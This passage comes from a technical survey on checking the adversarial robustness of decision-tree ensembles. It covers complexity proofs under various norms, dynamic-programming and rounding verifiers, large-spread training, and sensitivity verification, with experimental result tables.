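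- the first outputs −1 up to an income of 2 and +1 above it,
- the second outputs 0 up to 4 and +1 above it,
- the third outputs +2 up to 6 and −1 above it.

Their sum is 1 for incomes up to 2, 3 between 2 and 4, 4 between 4 and 6, and 1 above 6. The score of the whole ensemble is a sum of step functions like this one:

F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

Changing one feature therefore has the same effect on the score regardless of the other features' values. This is also true of deeper trees, as long as each tree tests only one feature. A tree with two levels of splits can make the effect of one feature depend on the value of another, and the hardness proof for depth two relies on this.

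### L∞: every feature at its worst

Within an L∞ radius of ε, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of what the other features do. The lowest score a positive input can reach is therefore the sum of the lowest values of the separate step functions, each taken over its own interval. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) used this to build a complete verifier in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. For each feature, the verifier sorts the thresholds within the interval, then goes through them in increasing order, updating a running total and recording its lowest value. Because of the sorting, this takes O(T log T) steps for T stumps.

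For an applicant with an income of 5 and a radius of 1.5, income can range from 3.5 to 6.5. The sum of the three stumps takes the values 3, 4 and 1 on this interval, so its minimum is 1. Adding the stumps' separate minimums would give a lower bound of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which no single income produces.

The verifier can also be used to find r*. As ε grows, the lowest reachable score changes only when another threshold comes within range, so there are at most T radii to try. Andriushchenko and Hein try them in ascending order until the class flips, which takes O(T² log T) steps. A binary search over the same radii would need only about log T runs of the verifier.

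Because the worst case is so quick to compute, it can also guide training. Andriushchenko and Hein add stumps one at a time, choosing each to minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of every training example. For a given feature and threshold, finding the best leaf values is a convex problem. The table shows their results on four of eight datasets. Robust error is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change within the radius. It is computed exactly, by the verifier for stumps and by an integer-programming solver for trees.

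| Data | L∞ radius | Ordinary stumps: test error | Ordinary stumps: robust error | Robust stumps: test error | Robust stumps: robust error | Robust trees of depth 4: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9% | 98.5% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7% | 54.5% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 35.7% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 99.9% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Speed-limit sign, 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 11.3% | 53.7% | 12.9% | 27.6% | 20.9% |

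Ordinary stumps are thus easy to check, but the checks mostly show that they are fragile. Robust training makes them much more robust, with a modest loss of accuracy. Deeper trees often help further, and the robust trees had a lower robust error than the robust stumps on seven of the eight datasets. Stumps cannot represent interactions between features, so restricting a model to stumps to make verification easy may reduce both accuracy and robustness.

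Bounding each stump separately was nearly exact in these experiments. For the ordinary stumps, it overstated the robust error by at most 2.1 percentage points.

### L0: the most damaging features

Under the L0 norm, an attacker may change k features by any amount. Wang and colleagues compute the largest loss of score that changing each feature can cause. This loss is the feature's current contribution minus the lowest value of its step function. They then sort these losses and add up the k largest. The input is robust exactly when the total is too small to flip the class. To find r*, we keep adding losses in descending order until the class flips.

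Wang and colleagues give the running time as O(T + d log d) for d features. This appears to assume that each feature's thresholds are already sorted, since sorting them would add a term of up to T log T.

The same paper applies the method to ensembles of 20 stumps, trained with the L∞ method of Andriushchenko and Hein. On the breast-cancer data, 95.62% of the test inputs were misclassified or could be misclassified after a change to one feature. For an L∞ radius of 0.3, the figure was 10.94%. On images of the digits 1 and 5, where no single pixel matters much, the figure for one-pixel changes was 4.50%, and an attacker could change 3.33 pixels on average without affecting the prediction.

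### L1 and L2: the knapsack problem

Under the L1 and L2 norms, all features share one budget, so moving one feature further leaves less for the others. Choosing which thresholds to cross is then a form of the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items has total weight at most C and total value at least D. Knapsack is NP-complete when the weights and values are whole numbers of any length.

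Wang and colleagues translate knapsack into the evasion question for every Lp norm with a finite p above 0. (For p below 1, Lp is not strictly a norm, but the proof still works.) Their construction has one feature and one stump per item. A slightly adjusted version, which avoids ties, is as follows:

- The input starts at 0 on every feature.
- Stump i subtracts vᵢ, the value of item i, from the score if xᵢ is above wᵢ^(1/p), where wᵢ is the item's weight.
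- The starting score is D − ½. We can spread this constant equally over the stumps, so no extra tree is needed.
- The radius is (C + ½)^(1/p).

The root is there because an Lp norm adds up p-th powers. Crossing threshold i adds just over wᵢ to this sum, and features that cross no threshold can stay at 0. The attacker can therefore cross a set of thresholds within the radius exactly when the weights of the corresponding items add up to less than C + ½, which for whole numbers means at most C. The score then becomes D − ½ minus the total value of these items, which is negative exactly when the total value is at least D. So an adversarial input exists if and only if the knapsack problem has a solution.

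For example, take three items with weights 2, 3 and 4, values 3, 4 and 5, a capacity of 5 and a target of 7. In L1 this gives three stumps with thresholds at distances 2, 3 and 4, and crossing them lowers the score by 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The starting score is 6.5 and the radius is 5.5. The table lists every set of thresholds the attacker could cross, with the distances again given as limits.

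| Thresholds crossed | Loss | Score | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| second | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| third | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| first and second | 7 | −0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3.61 | 3 |
| first and third | 8 | −1.5 | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 4 |
| second and third | 9 | −2.5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| all three | 12 | −5.5 | 3 | 9 | 5.39 | 4 |

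Within an L1 radius of 5.5, only crossing the first two thresholds together flips the class. Crossing a single threshold is not enough, and every other pair is too far away.

The other two norms don't require a search. In L0, a budget of one feature lets the attacker lower the score by at most 5, which isn't enough to change the class, but a budget of two allows 5 + 4 = 9, which is. This is a knapsack problem in which all the items weigh the same, so the best choice is to take the most valuable ones. In L∞, the radius limits each feature separately, so crossing one threshold doesn't leave less room to cross another. A radius of 4.5 lets the attacker cross all three, and the score falls to −5.5.

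Simple rules of thumb fail in L1. Taking the largest losses first, as in L0, would select the second and third thresholds, at a total distance of 7. Starting with the threshold that gives the greatest loss per unit of distance can also fail. Suppose the starting score and the radius are both 4.5. Crossing the third threshold alone would flip the class, but this rule selects the first, which has the best ratio, 3/2. The attacker then has only 2.5 of the radius left and cannot reach either of the others.

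### When the distances are irrational

In L1 every number in the construction has a short decimal form, but in L2 an item of weight 2 needs a threshold at √2, which the reduction can't write out exactly as a decimal because it has infinitely many digits. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this problem.

Rounding solves the problem because the weights are whole numbers, so a set that is too heavy exceeds C by at least 1. With n items, we can round each threshold up so that its square exceeds the item's weight by at most 1/(4n). The squares for a set that fits then add up to at most C + ¼, while those for a set that is too heavy add up to at least C + 1. Any radius whose square lies strictly between these two bounds separates the sets that fit from those that don't. In the example, we can use thresholds of 1.42, 1.74 and 2 with a radius of 2.35, whose square is about 5.52. The squares of the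 first two thresholds add up to about 5.04, and those of any other pair add up to more than 6.

The number of digits this requires grows only with the logarithm of n and the length of the weights, so the translation still takes polynomial time. The same argument works for any other fixed p.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, which studies specially trained ensembles, gives a similar proof for L1 that uses only fractions. The proof reduces from subset sum, as the hardness proof for two linear models did. Each number in the list is both the threshold of a stump and the change in score from crossing it. Finding the best attack is therefore hard even when the change in score per unit of distance is almost the same for all the stumps.

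### Pseudo-polynomial time

Knapsack is one of the easier NP-complete problems, because a simple table solves it quickly when the numbers are small. The table has a row for each feature and a column for each whole-number distance up to the radius. Each entry records the largest loss that is possible using only the features so far and at most that distance. For the example, it looks like this:

| Features used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
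|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| first two | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

To fill in an entry, we compare two options. We can leave the new feature alone and copy the entry above, or cross its threshold and add its loss to an entry further left in the row above. For example, in the second row at distance 5, crossing the second threshold uses 3 units and leaves 2 for the first feature, so the loss is 4 + 3 = 7. This exceeds the starting score of 6.5, so the input is not robust. A feature with several thresholds gives more options to compare, but the method is the same. Building a solution from the solutions of smaller problems in this way is called dynamic programming.

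The number of steps is roughly the number of stumps times the number of columns. This is polynomial in the value of the radius but not in the number of digits needed to write it, so the algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial. A radius of 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write, but the table would need about 10³⁰ columns. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) explain in *Additive Models Explained* that such a problem is solvable in polynomial time if its numbers are written in unary, where 5 is five marks, so reducing the precision of a model's weights can make it tractable.

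For stumps, the number of columns in the table depends on how many decimal places the distances have. With an L1 radius of 0.3 and two decimal places, 30 steps of 0.01 cover the radius. Six decimal places require 300,000 steps, and fifteen require 3 × 10¹⁴. For L2, as *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* explains, the table adds squared distances, which have twice as many decimal places. Distances with two decimal places then require 900 steps, and those with six require 9 × 10¹⁰. The paper also notes that practitioners often discretise features before training, which keeps these numbers down.

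The problem is easy for stumps if the distances are coarse, but it is hard for deeper trees even if all the numbers are small. The ensemble built from MAX-2-SAT uses no number larger than the number of clauses, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm would run on it in polynomial time. No such algorithm therefore exists for trees of depth two unless P = NP, which makes the problem strongly NP-hard.

### Rounding the distances

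If the distances have too many digits for an exact table, we can round them down to multiples of some step. Rounding down never increases the total distance an attack requires, so the verifier misses no attacks, but it may raise false alarms. In the example with an L1 radius of 4.5, the input is robust because r* is 5. With a step of 1, the distances stay at 2, 3 and 4, and the verifier certifies the input. With a step of 2, they become 2, 2 and 4. Crossing the first two thresholds then appears to require a total distance of only 4, which is within the radius, so the verifier cannot certify the input.

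Wang and colleagues tested a verifier of this kind for the L1 norm against an exact integer-programming solver, again on ensembles of 20 stumps. The rounded method's error also includes any robust inputs it failed to certify.

| Data | L1 radius | Step | Exact error | Error with rounding | Exact time per input | Time with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 0.030 s | 0.00025 s |
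| Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 0.017 s | 0.0004 s |
| Shoes (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10.45% | 10.55% | 0.105 s | 0.0013 s |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 3.30% | 3.35% | 0.11 s | 0.0013 s |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 9.64% | 9.69% | 0.099 s | 0.0012 s |

The two errors never differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. On the last dataset, which has about 2,000 test images, the gap is a single image. The rounded method was also about 40 to 120 times faster. But these models are small, and the exact solver took at most about a tenth of a second, so the experiment gives little evidence of how either method would perform with hundreds of stumps.

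The speed matters most during training, which solves the problem many times. Wang and colleagues used the rounded table to train stumps for robustness in L1. On the breast-cancer data with an L1 radius of 1, the robust error was 99.27% for stumps trained for L∞ robustness and 35.77% for those trained for L1. All the features lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker with that radius can set any one feature to any value in its range, which makes the poor result of L∞ training unsurprising.

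Rounding can also guarantee an estimate of r* to within 1% in polynomial time. Consider the nearest adversarial input in L1, and let W be the largest change it makes to any one feature. We don't know W, but it must be the distance to some threshold, so we can try each of these distances in turn. With d features, r* is between W and dW. We ignore thresholds further away than W and round the remaining distances down to multiples of W/(100d). Rounding lowers the total distance by at most W/100, which is at most 1% of r*. The table needs only about 100d² columns, or 250,000 for 50 features, however many digits the original distances have. The best attack found over all the guesses is at most 1% further away than the nearest one. For L2, the same method works on squared distances. For trees of depth two, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor in these norms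 unless P = NP.

### Rounding the leaf values

The table can instead have a column for each possible loss, with entries that record the smallest distance needed to cause it. Its size then depends on the leaf values instead of the distances. If 500 stumps each cast one vote of +1 or −1, the total can fall by at most 1,000, so the table is small even if the thresholds have many digits. Computing r* for a majority vote of stumps therefore takes polynomial time in L1 and L2 as well. The problem is hard only when the distances and the leaf values both have many digits, as they can in a boosted model.

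*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses a table over leaf values, typically rounded to one of 100 levels, for a different purpose. It replaces the ensemble with a smoothed version, which predicts the class that the ensemble would give most often if random noise were added to the input. For most models, one has to estimate the probability of each class from many random samples. With stumps, the noise affects each feature's step function independently, so combining the step functions one by one in the table gives the exact probabilities.

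A known theorem then converts the probability into a guaranteed radius. If the noise on each feature is uniform between −λ and λ, and the predicted class has probability q, then no change of L1 size below 2λ(q − ½) can alter the smoothed prediction. With λ = 1 and q = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.8. Horváth and colleagues report that computing these guarantees for about 2,000 digit images, with over 500 stumps, took around 1.2 seconds in total. They also handle data that mix numerical and categorical features, using the L0 method of Wang and colleagues to compute the worst effect of changing a few categories. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so the original ensemble may still change its prediction within that radius. Even for the smoothed model, the guaranteed radius is only a lower bound on r*.

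## Ensembles trained so that they can be checked

The hardness proofs for trees with two or more levels of splits rely on different trees testing the same feature at the same threshold, so a change that raises one tree's output may lower another's. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) proposed verifiable learning, which means training ensembles in which this cannot happen.

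### Thresholds that are far apart

An ensemble is large-spread for a radius ε if every two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that split on x₁ at 10, 12 and 17, and a radius of 2. At x₁ = 11, lowering x₁ to 10 changes one tree's vote and raising it above 12 changes another's, but no value does both. Two of the three trees are therefore fragile on their own, yet the majority cannot change. The thresholds at 12 and 17 cause no such conflict because they are more than 4 apart, so no input is within 2 of both.

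In general, a change of at most ε can move feature f of an input across a threshold only if that threshold is within ε of the feature's value. If two trees both had such a threshold for f, the two thresholds would be within 2ε of each other, which the definition forbids. Changing a feature within the radius can therefore affect at most one tree.

It follows that any permitted change splits into parts, one per tree, that alter different features. Conversely, we can add up attacks on different trees, and each still works, as long as each attack alters only the features that it has to move across a threshold. The size of the combined change is the sum of the parts' sizes in L0 and L1, the square root of the sum of their squares in L2, and the largest of them in L∞.

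An L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount, so no spacing between thresholds is wide enough, and the trees must not share any features.

### Majority votes

For a majority vote of m trees, with m odd, an attack succeeds if at least (m + 1)/2 trees vote for the other class. The algorithm of Calzavara and colleagues finds the smallest attack on each tree with the linear-time method for a single tree. This attack has size zero if the tree already votes for the other class. The algorithm then sorts the attacks by size and combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest. If the combined size is at most ε, the input is not robust. Otherwise it is robust, because any successful attack must make at least (m + 1)/2 trees vote for the other class, and the part of the attack that affects each of these trees is at least as large as the smallest attack on that tree.

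For example, three trees all vote "yes" at the input (5, 5, 5, 5), and the radius is 2. Trees A and B both test x₁, but their thresholds are 5 apart, more than the required 4.

| Tree | Votes "no" if | Cheapest change | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ > 6 | x₁ down 1, x₂ up 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| B | x₃ ≤ 3.5 or x₁ > 9 | x₃ down 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | x₄ ≤ 3.2 | x₄ down 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

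Two "no" votes change the class. In L1, the pair that needs the smallest perturbation is B and C, at 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3, so the input is robust. In L2 it is A and B, at √(2 + 2.25) ≈ 2.06, so the input is again robust, but narrowly. In L∞ the same pair needs a perturbation of 1.5, so the input is not robust.

With N nodes in the whole ensemble, the algorithm takes O(N + m log m) steps in every norm.

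### Boosted trees: cost against gain

Sorting by perturbation size works because every tree's vote counts the same. In a boosted model, a small perturbation that attacks one tree may barely change the score, while a large one that attacks another changes it a lot. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, which extends the approach to these models, illustrates this tradeoff with a single tree. The input (9.1, 0.1) has a negative class and reaches a leaf with value 0.2. Raising x₁ by 1 takes it to a leaf with value 0.3, a gain of 0.1 for the attacker. Raising x₂ by 5 takes it to a leaf with value 0.8, a gain of 0.6. Which attack is better depends on how much of the radius the attacker needs for the other trees.

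In L∞, attacks on different trees do not conflict because they do not share a budget. The verifier picks the most damaging leaf within reach in each tree and adds up the gains. The input is robust exactly when the total is too small to flip the class. This takes O(N) steps and amounts to bounding each tree separately, which is complete for large-spread ensembles but not for ensembles in general. In the loan example, the lender's two trees split on income at 4 and 6, so they are large-spread only for radii below 1. This is why the separate bounds could fail at 1.5.

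In L0 the attacker has a budget of features to change. For stumps, it was enough to sort the features by the damage each could do, but in a deeper tree a large gain may require several changes together. The verifier therefore fills in a table like the one for the knapsack problem, choosing at most one leaf from each tree. Suppose that, in some ensemble,

- tree A offers a gain of 1 for one change or 4 for two changes,
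- tree B offers a gain of 2 for one change,
- tree C offers a gain of 3 for two changes.

The entries show the largest total gain for each number of changes:

| Trees used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If the score starts at 5.5, two changes cannot make it negative but three can, so r* is 3. The method relies on the trees sharing no features, since otherwise an attack on tree C might undo an earlier one on tree A.

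For L1 and L2 the columns stand for distances or squared distances, as they did for stumps, so the method takes pseudo-polynomial time.

### What the hardness theorem proves

According to a theorem in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, checking large-spread boosted ensembles is NP-hard in L0 and in Lp for every positive integer p. The proof, a reduction from subset sum, is correct for L1 but fails for L0, where the claim is almost certainly false.

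For each number s in the list, the proof for L0 creates s new features and a tree that tests them one after another. The tree outputs s if all s features have changed and 0 otherwise. If the radius and the score needed to flip the class both equal the target G, an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to G.

This equivalence is correct, but the reduction is not polynomial because its output is too long. The tree for a 31-digit number would need at least 10³⁰ features. The proof treats the reduction as polynomial because it need not write out every leaf, but even the list of input values would be far too long. The reduction is polynomial only if the subset-sum numbers are written in unary, and in that form subset sum can be solved in polynomial time. The proof therefore does not establish that the L0 problem is NP-hard.

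The paper's own algorithm solves the L0 problem in polynomial time. The paper gives its running time as O(m·ε·2^D) for m trees of depth at most D, and calls this pseudo-polynomial because ε need not be polynomial in the size of the ensemble. But changing a feature that no tree tests has no effect, so a radius larger than the number of tested features, d, gives the same answer as a radius of d. The factor 2^D is only an upper bound on the number of leaves in a tree, and the algorithm needs to try only the leaves that exist. Filling the table therefore takes about d steps per leaf of the ensemble. This is polynomial however many digits the leaf values have, so the L0 problem cannot be NP-hard unless P = NP.

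The theorem is true for p ≥ 2, but the printed proof needs a repair there too. The proof raises the thresholds, leaf values, radius and target of the L1 construction to the p-th power. For example, the numbers 3 and 4 with a target of 7 and p = 2 give leaf values of 9 and 16 and a target score of 49. The attacker can reach at most 25, so the ensemble is robust even though 3 + 4 = 7. The knapsack proof by Wang and colleagues fills the gap, because its stumps all test different features and are therefore large-spread for every radius.

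Spreading the thresholds thus removes the conflicts between trees, but the budgeting problem remains. Under the L1 and L2 norms, a boosted large-spread ensemble is about as hard to check as an ensemble of stumps.

### Training

Ordinary training rarely produces a large-spread ensemble, because many trees split on the same few informative features at similar values. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees violated the large-spread condition.

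Even in a forest where some trees are compatible, finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from clique, with one feature for each pair of vertices not joined by an edge and one tree for each vertex. Each tree tests the features of all the pairs that include its vertex. Two trees share a feature exactly when no edge joins their vertices, so a large-spread subset of s trees corresponds to a clique of size s.

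Calzavara and colleagues therefore select trees greedily and also alter them. They train two to six times as many trees as they need, start from a random one, and repeatedly add the tree with the fewest features in conflict with those already chosen. Wherever two thresholds are too close, the algorithm pushes them apart by a random amount. Moving one threshold can create a new conflict, so the algorithm repeats this for up to 100 or 500 rounds and discards the tree if conflicts remain. For some large ensembles, they first divided the features into as many as six groups and trained a smaller ensemble on each. A forest of 101 trees took up to 1,835 seconds to train this way, although most took far less.

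For boosted trees, which are trained one at a time, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* uses a simpler rule, built into the LightGBM library. Once a tree has split a feature at some threshold, no later tree may split that feature within 2ε of that threshold. Fewer splits remain available as training goes on, so training may have to stop early, especially when the radius ε is large. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, about 33 trees can use it when ε = 0.015, but only four can when ε = 0.15. Under the L0 norm, only one tree can use each feature.

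Training therefore fixes both the radius ε and the norm. We can check the finished model at any smaller radius, so the method finds r* exactly if r* is at most ε. If r* is larger, the method shows only that it exceeds ε. (L0 is an exception, because trees with no features in common satisfy the condition at every radius.) Beyond ε, the L∞ method is still sound but no longer complete. In L1 and L2, the method can miss attacks beyond ε, because a single change to a shared feature may affect two trees at once and be smaller than the two separate changes added together.

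The guarantee also applies only to the model trained under the rule. If a bank already uses an ordinary boosted model, it learns nothing about that model's robustness by training a large-spread one on the same data. To get the guarantee, the bank has to replace the old model.

### Accuracy and robustness

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* tests the rule on three binary classification problems: telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST, telling 2s from 6s in MNIST, and detecting spam web pages in Webspam. The image datasets have 784 features and about 14,000 examples each, and Webspam has 254 features and 350,000 examples. For each norm and radius, the experiment compares the ordinary boosted model that has the highest validation accuracy to the best large-spread model, allowing up to 500 trees.

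Robustness here is the share of test inputs for which the model predicts the correct class everywhere within the radius. The new verifier computes it exactly for the large-spread models. For the ordinary models, the experiment uses an exact verifier called SILVA in L∞ and the integer-programming method of Kantchelian and colleagues in L0 and L1, with a limit of 10 seconds per input. If a check reaches the limit, the input could be robust or not, so the result is an interval. The table gives the results at the largest radius tested for each norm.

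| Data | Norm and radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MNIST | L∞, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | L0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.96 |
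| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Webspam | L∞, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 ± 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | L0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not available | 0.79 |
| Webspam | L1, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not available | 0.89 |

Accuracy falls by at most 0.03, and in L∞ the loss is zero to two decimal places. The 0.03 losses all occur on Webspam in L0 and L1, where the rule restricts the reuse of features most.

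The effect on robustness is less clear. On Webspam in L∞, SILVA ran out of time on about 36% of the inputs, so the ordinary model's robustness could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.97. The large-spread model's is 0.96, so the ordinary model might even be slightly better. On MNIST in L0, the large-spread model is clearly more robust, at 0.96 compared with at most 0.65 for the ordinary model. On Fashion-MNIST in L1, the large-spread model is less robust, probably because it is noticeably smaller. Two entries are missing because integer programming was too slow to give a useful interval. In L0, it exceeded the time limit on more than 90% of the Webspam inputs.

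A longer limit would narrow these intervals, but perhaps not close them. Calzavara and colleagues ran SILVA on an ordinary forest of 101 trees for about 4,200 MNIST images. SILVA left 434 images undecided with a limit of one second per image, 190 with one minute, and 166 with three minutes. The same 166 were still undecided with ten minutes. Their own verifier checked all the images in 129 seconds for a large-spread forest of the same size.

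The boosted experiments also include a speed test on 500 inputs, comparing ordinary and large-spread models with the same number of trees and nodes. At the largest L∞ radius, SILVA took 3,448 seconds on Fashion-MNIST and 2,142 on Webspam, while the new verifier took 4 seconds on each. On MNIST, however, SILVA was just as fast as the new verifier at the two larger radii, and at the smallest it took 1 second while the new verifier took 13. The authors could not explain why that model was so easy to check. An ordinary ensemble may therefore be easy to check too, but this is not guaranteed in advance.

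Random forests lose more accuracy under the large-spread condition than boosted models do. With 101 trees and the largest radius, the forests' accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.85 on Webspam and from 0.98 to 0.88 on a malware dataset. On Webspam, Calzavara and colleagues found that the ordinary forest relied partly on features whose values are mostly close to 0, where useful thresholds must be close together. The large-spread forest relied more on features with scattered values. A large-spread boosted model of the same size reached 0.97 accuracy at the largest radius. Each boosted tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, which may help make up for the splits that the condition forbids.

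### Spam on Twitter

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* also applies the method to two tabular security problems, detecting spam accounts and spam links on Twitter. The account data have 15 features, of which an attacker can change eight cheaply, and the link data have 25, of which four are cheap. The experiment checks three properties from earlier work, each of which limits how far the score may move:

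| Property | Permitted change to the input | Limit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | one chosen cheap feature, by any amount | moves by at most 8 |
| Maximum score decrease | one cheap feature, by any amount | falls by at most 3.9 |
| Small neighbourhood | every feature, by up to 0.1 standard deviations (accounts) or 1.5 (links) | moves by at most 5 (accounts) or 15 (links) |

The same algorithms can check these properties because they compute the largest possible change in the score. For stability, the large-spread condition only has to apply to the chosen feature, such as the number of tweets per day, so it hardly restricts training.

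The large-spread models satisfied all three properties on every test input. Their accuracy was at most 0.02 lower than that of ordinary boosted models, and checking a property took at most 3 seconds for the 4,000 test accounts and 12 seconds for the 63,401 test links. The best model for links recognised spam poorly at first, so training had to give spam examples extra weight.

These perfect results are weaker than they look, because the limits are loose. LightGBM turns a score into a probability with the logistic function, so a drop of 8 in the score can take the predicted probability of spam from 98% to below 2%. A model can therefore satisfy the stability property even if a spammer can evade it by changing a single feature. No available tool could check the ordinary models, so the experiment does not show whether they would have passed too. The earlier work also required the properties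 to hold for every possible input, whereas this experiment checked them only around the test inputs.

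## Asking about all inputs instead of one

A bank that says an applicant's sex never affects its loan decisions is making a claim about every input its model could receive.

It is easy to check whether changing one feature can flip the class of a given input. The model's output can change only when the feature crosses a threshold, so a feature with 200 thresholds requires 201 evaluations, one for each interval.

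The answer for one input may not hold for another. In the two-tree lending model from the first section, savings don't affect the decision for the applicant at (5, 6), because everyone with an income above 4 gets the loan. But for an applicant with an income of 3, lowering savings from 6 to 4 changes the decision from approval to refusal. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call an ensemble sensitive to a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature receive different classes. They proved that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete, even if every tree has at most three levels of splits.

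### A variable that acts as a switch

The reduction starts from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. It adds a new variable, z, and a clause that contains only z, written three times to make three literals. Each clause then becomes a clause tree, as in the proof for general ensembles, so the score is positive only if every clause is true.

If z is false, the new clause is false and the score is negative. If z is true, the score is positive exactly when the other variables satisfy the original formula. Changing z can therefore flip the class of some input if and only if the original formula is satisfiable.

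Take the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), which is true when exactly one of the variables is true. With the clause for z there are three trees, and each outputs +1 if its clause is true and −3 if it is false. (Ahmad and colleagues divide these values by the number of trees, which does not affect the sign of the score.)

| (x₁, x₂) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score if z = 0 | Score if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
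| (0, 0) | −3 | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | −3 | −5 | −1 |

Changing z flips the class in the two middle rows, which are the satisfying assignments. If we add the clauses x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ x₂, no assignment satisfies the formula, so the score is negative for every input, whatever the value of z.

In the table, z raises the score by 4 in every row. Working out how far z can move the score is trivial, but finding an input whose score is close enough to zero for that move to change the class is hard. The same distinction applies to the large-spread Twitter spam detectors, whose stability property limits how far one chosen feature can move the score. Only one tree in such a model tests that feature, so a verifier could check stability for all inputs in polynomial time by comparing pairs of that tree's leaves. Deciding whether the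 feature can ever flip the class is still NP-hard, because the reduction also tests z in only one tree.

### Why the earlier proof is not enough

The proof by Kantchelian and colleagues shows that it is hard to decide whether an ensemble has any positive input. Deciding whether the class can change when all the features may vary is almost the same problem, and Ahmad and colleagues show that it is NP-hard too.

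The existence of a positive and a negative input doesn't show that one chosen feature matters, because the two inputs may differ in many features. A formula can be satisfiable even if one of its variables never matters. For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) is true exactly when x₁ is true, so x₂ never matters. The added clause solves this problem by supplying a variable that matters whenever the formula is satisfiable.

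The same construction works for any ensemble. We can add a stump on a new yes/no feature that outputs 0 for "yes" and, for "no", subtracts more than the other trees can add. The new ensemble is sensitive to that feature exactly when the old one has a positive input. Applying this to the depth-two ensemble built from MAX-2-SAT shows that checking sensitivity is NP-hard for trees with two levels of splits, a case that Ahmad and colleagues left open.

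This device doesn't work for ensembles of stumps, because their highest score is easy to compute. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that sensitivity to a single feature is still NP-hard for stumps. They reduce from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target T. Each number gets a yes/no feature and a stump that adds the number to the score if the feature is "yes". One more stump, on a feature f, outputs −T − ½ for "no" and −T + ½ for "yes". Changing f flips the class exactly when the selected numbers add up to T. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, selecting 3 and 8 gives scores of −½ and +½, while selecting only 8 gives −3½ and −2½. As with the knapsack problem, this can be solved quickly with a table of possible totals if the leaf values have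 few digits.

Ahmad and colleagues extend the hardness result from one feature to any fixed number k by adding k − 1 features that have no effect on the output. Changing the k features can then change the class only if changing the original feature alone can.

Having few trees does help. Two inputs reach at most two leaves in each tree, so for K trees with n leaves each there are at most n^(2K) choices to check, which is polynomial for any fixed K. Ahmad and colleagues remark that the problem stays NP-hard when the number of trees is fixed and their depth varies, but this cannot be right unless P = NP. (The exponent probably has to grow with K, since the added stump carries over the W[1]-hardness of the evasion question.)

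### Confidence margins and running times

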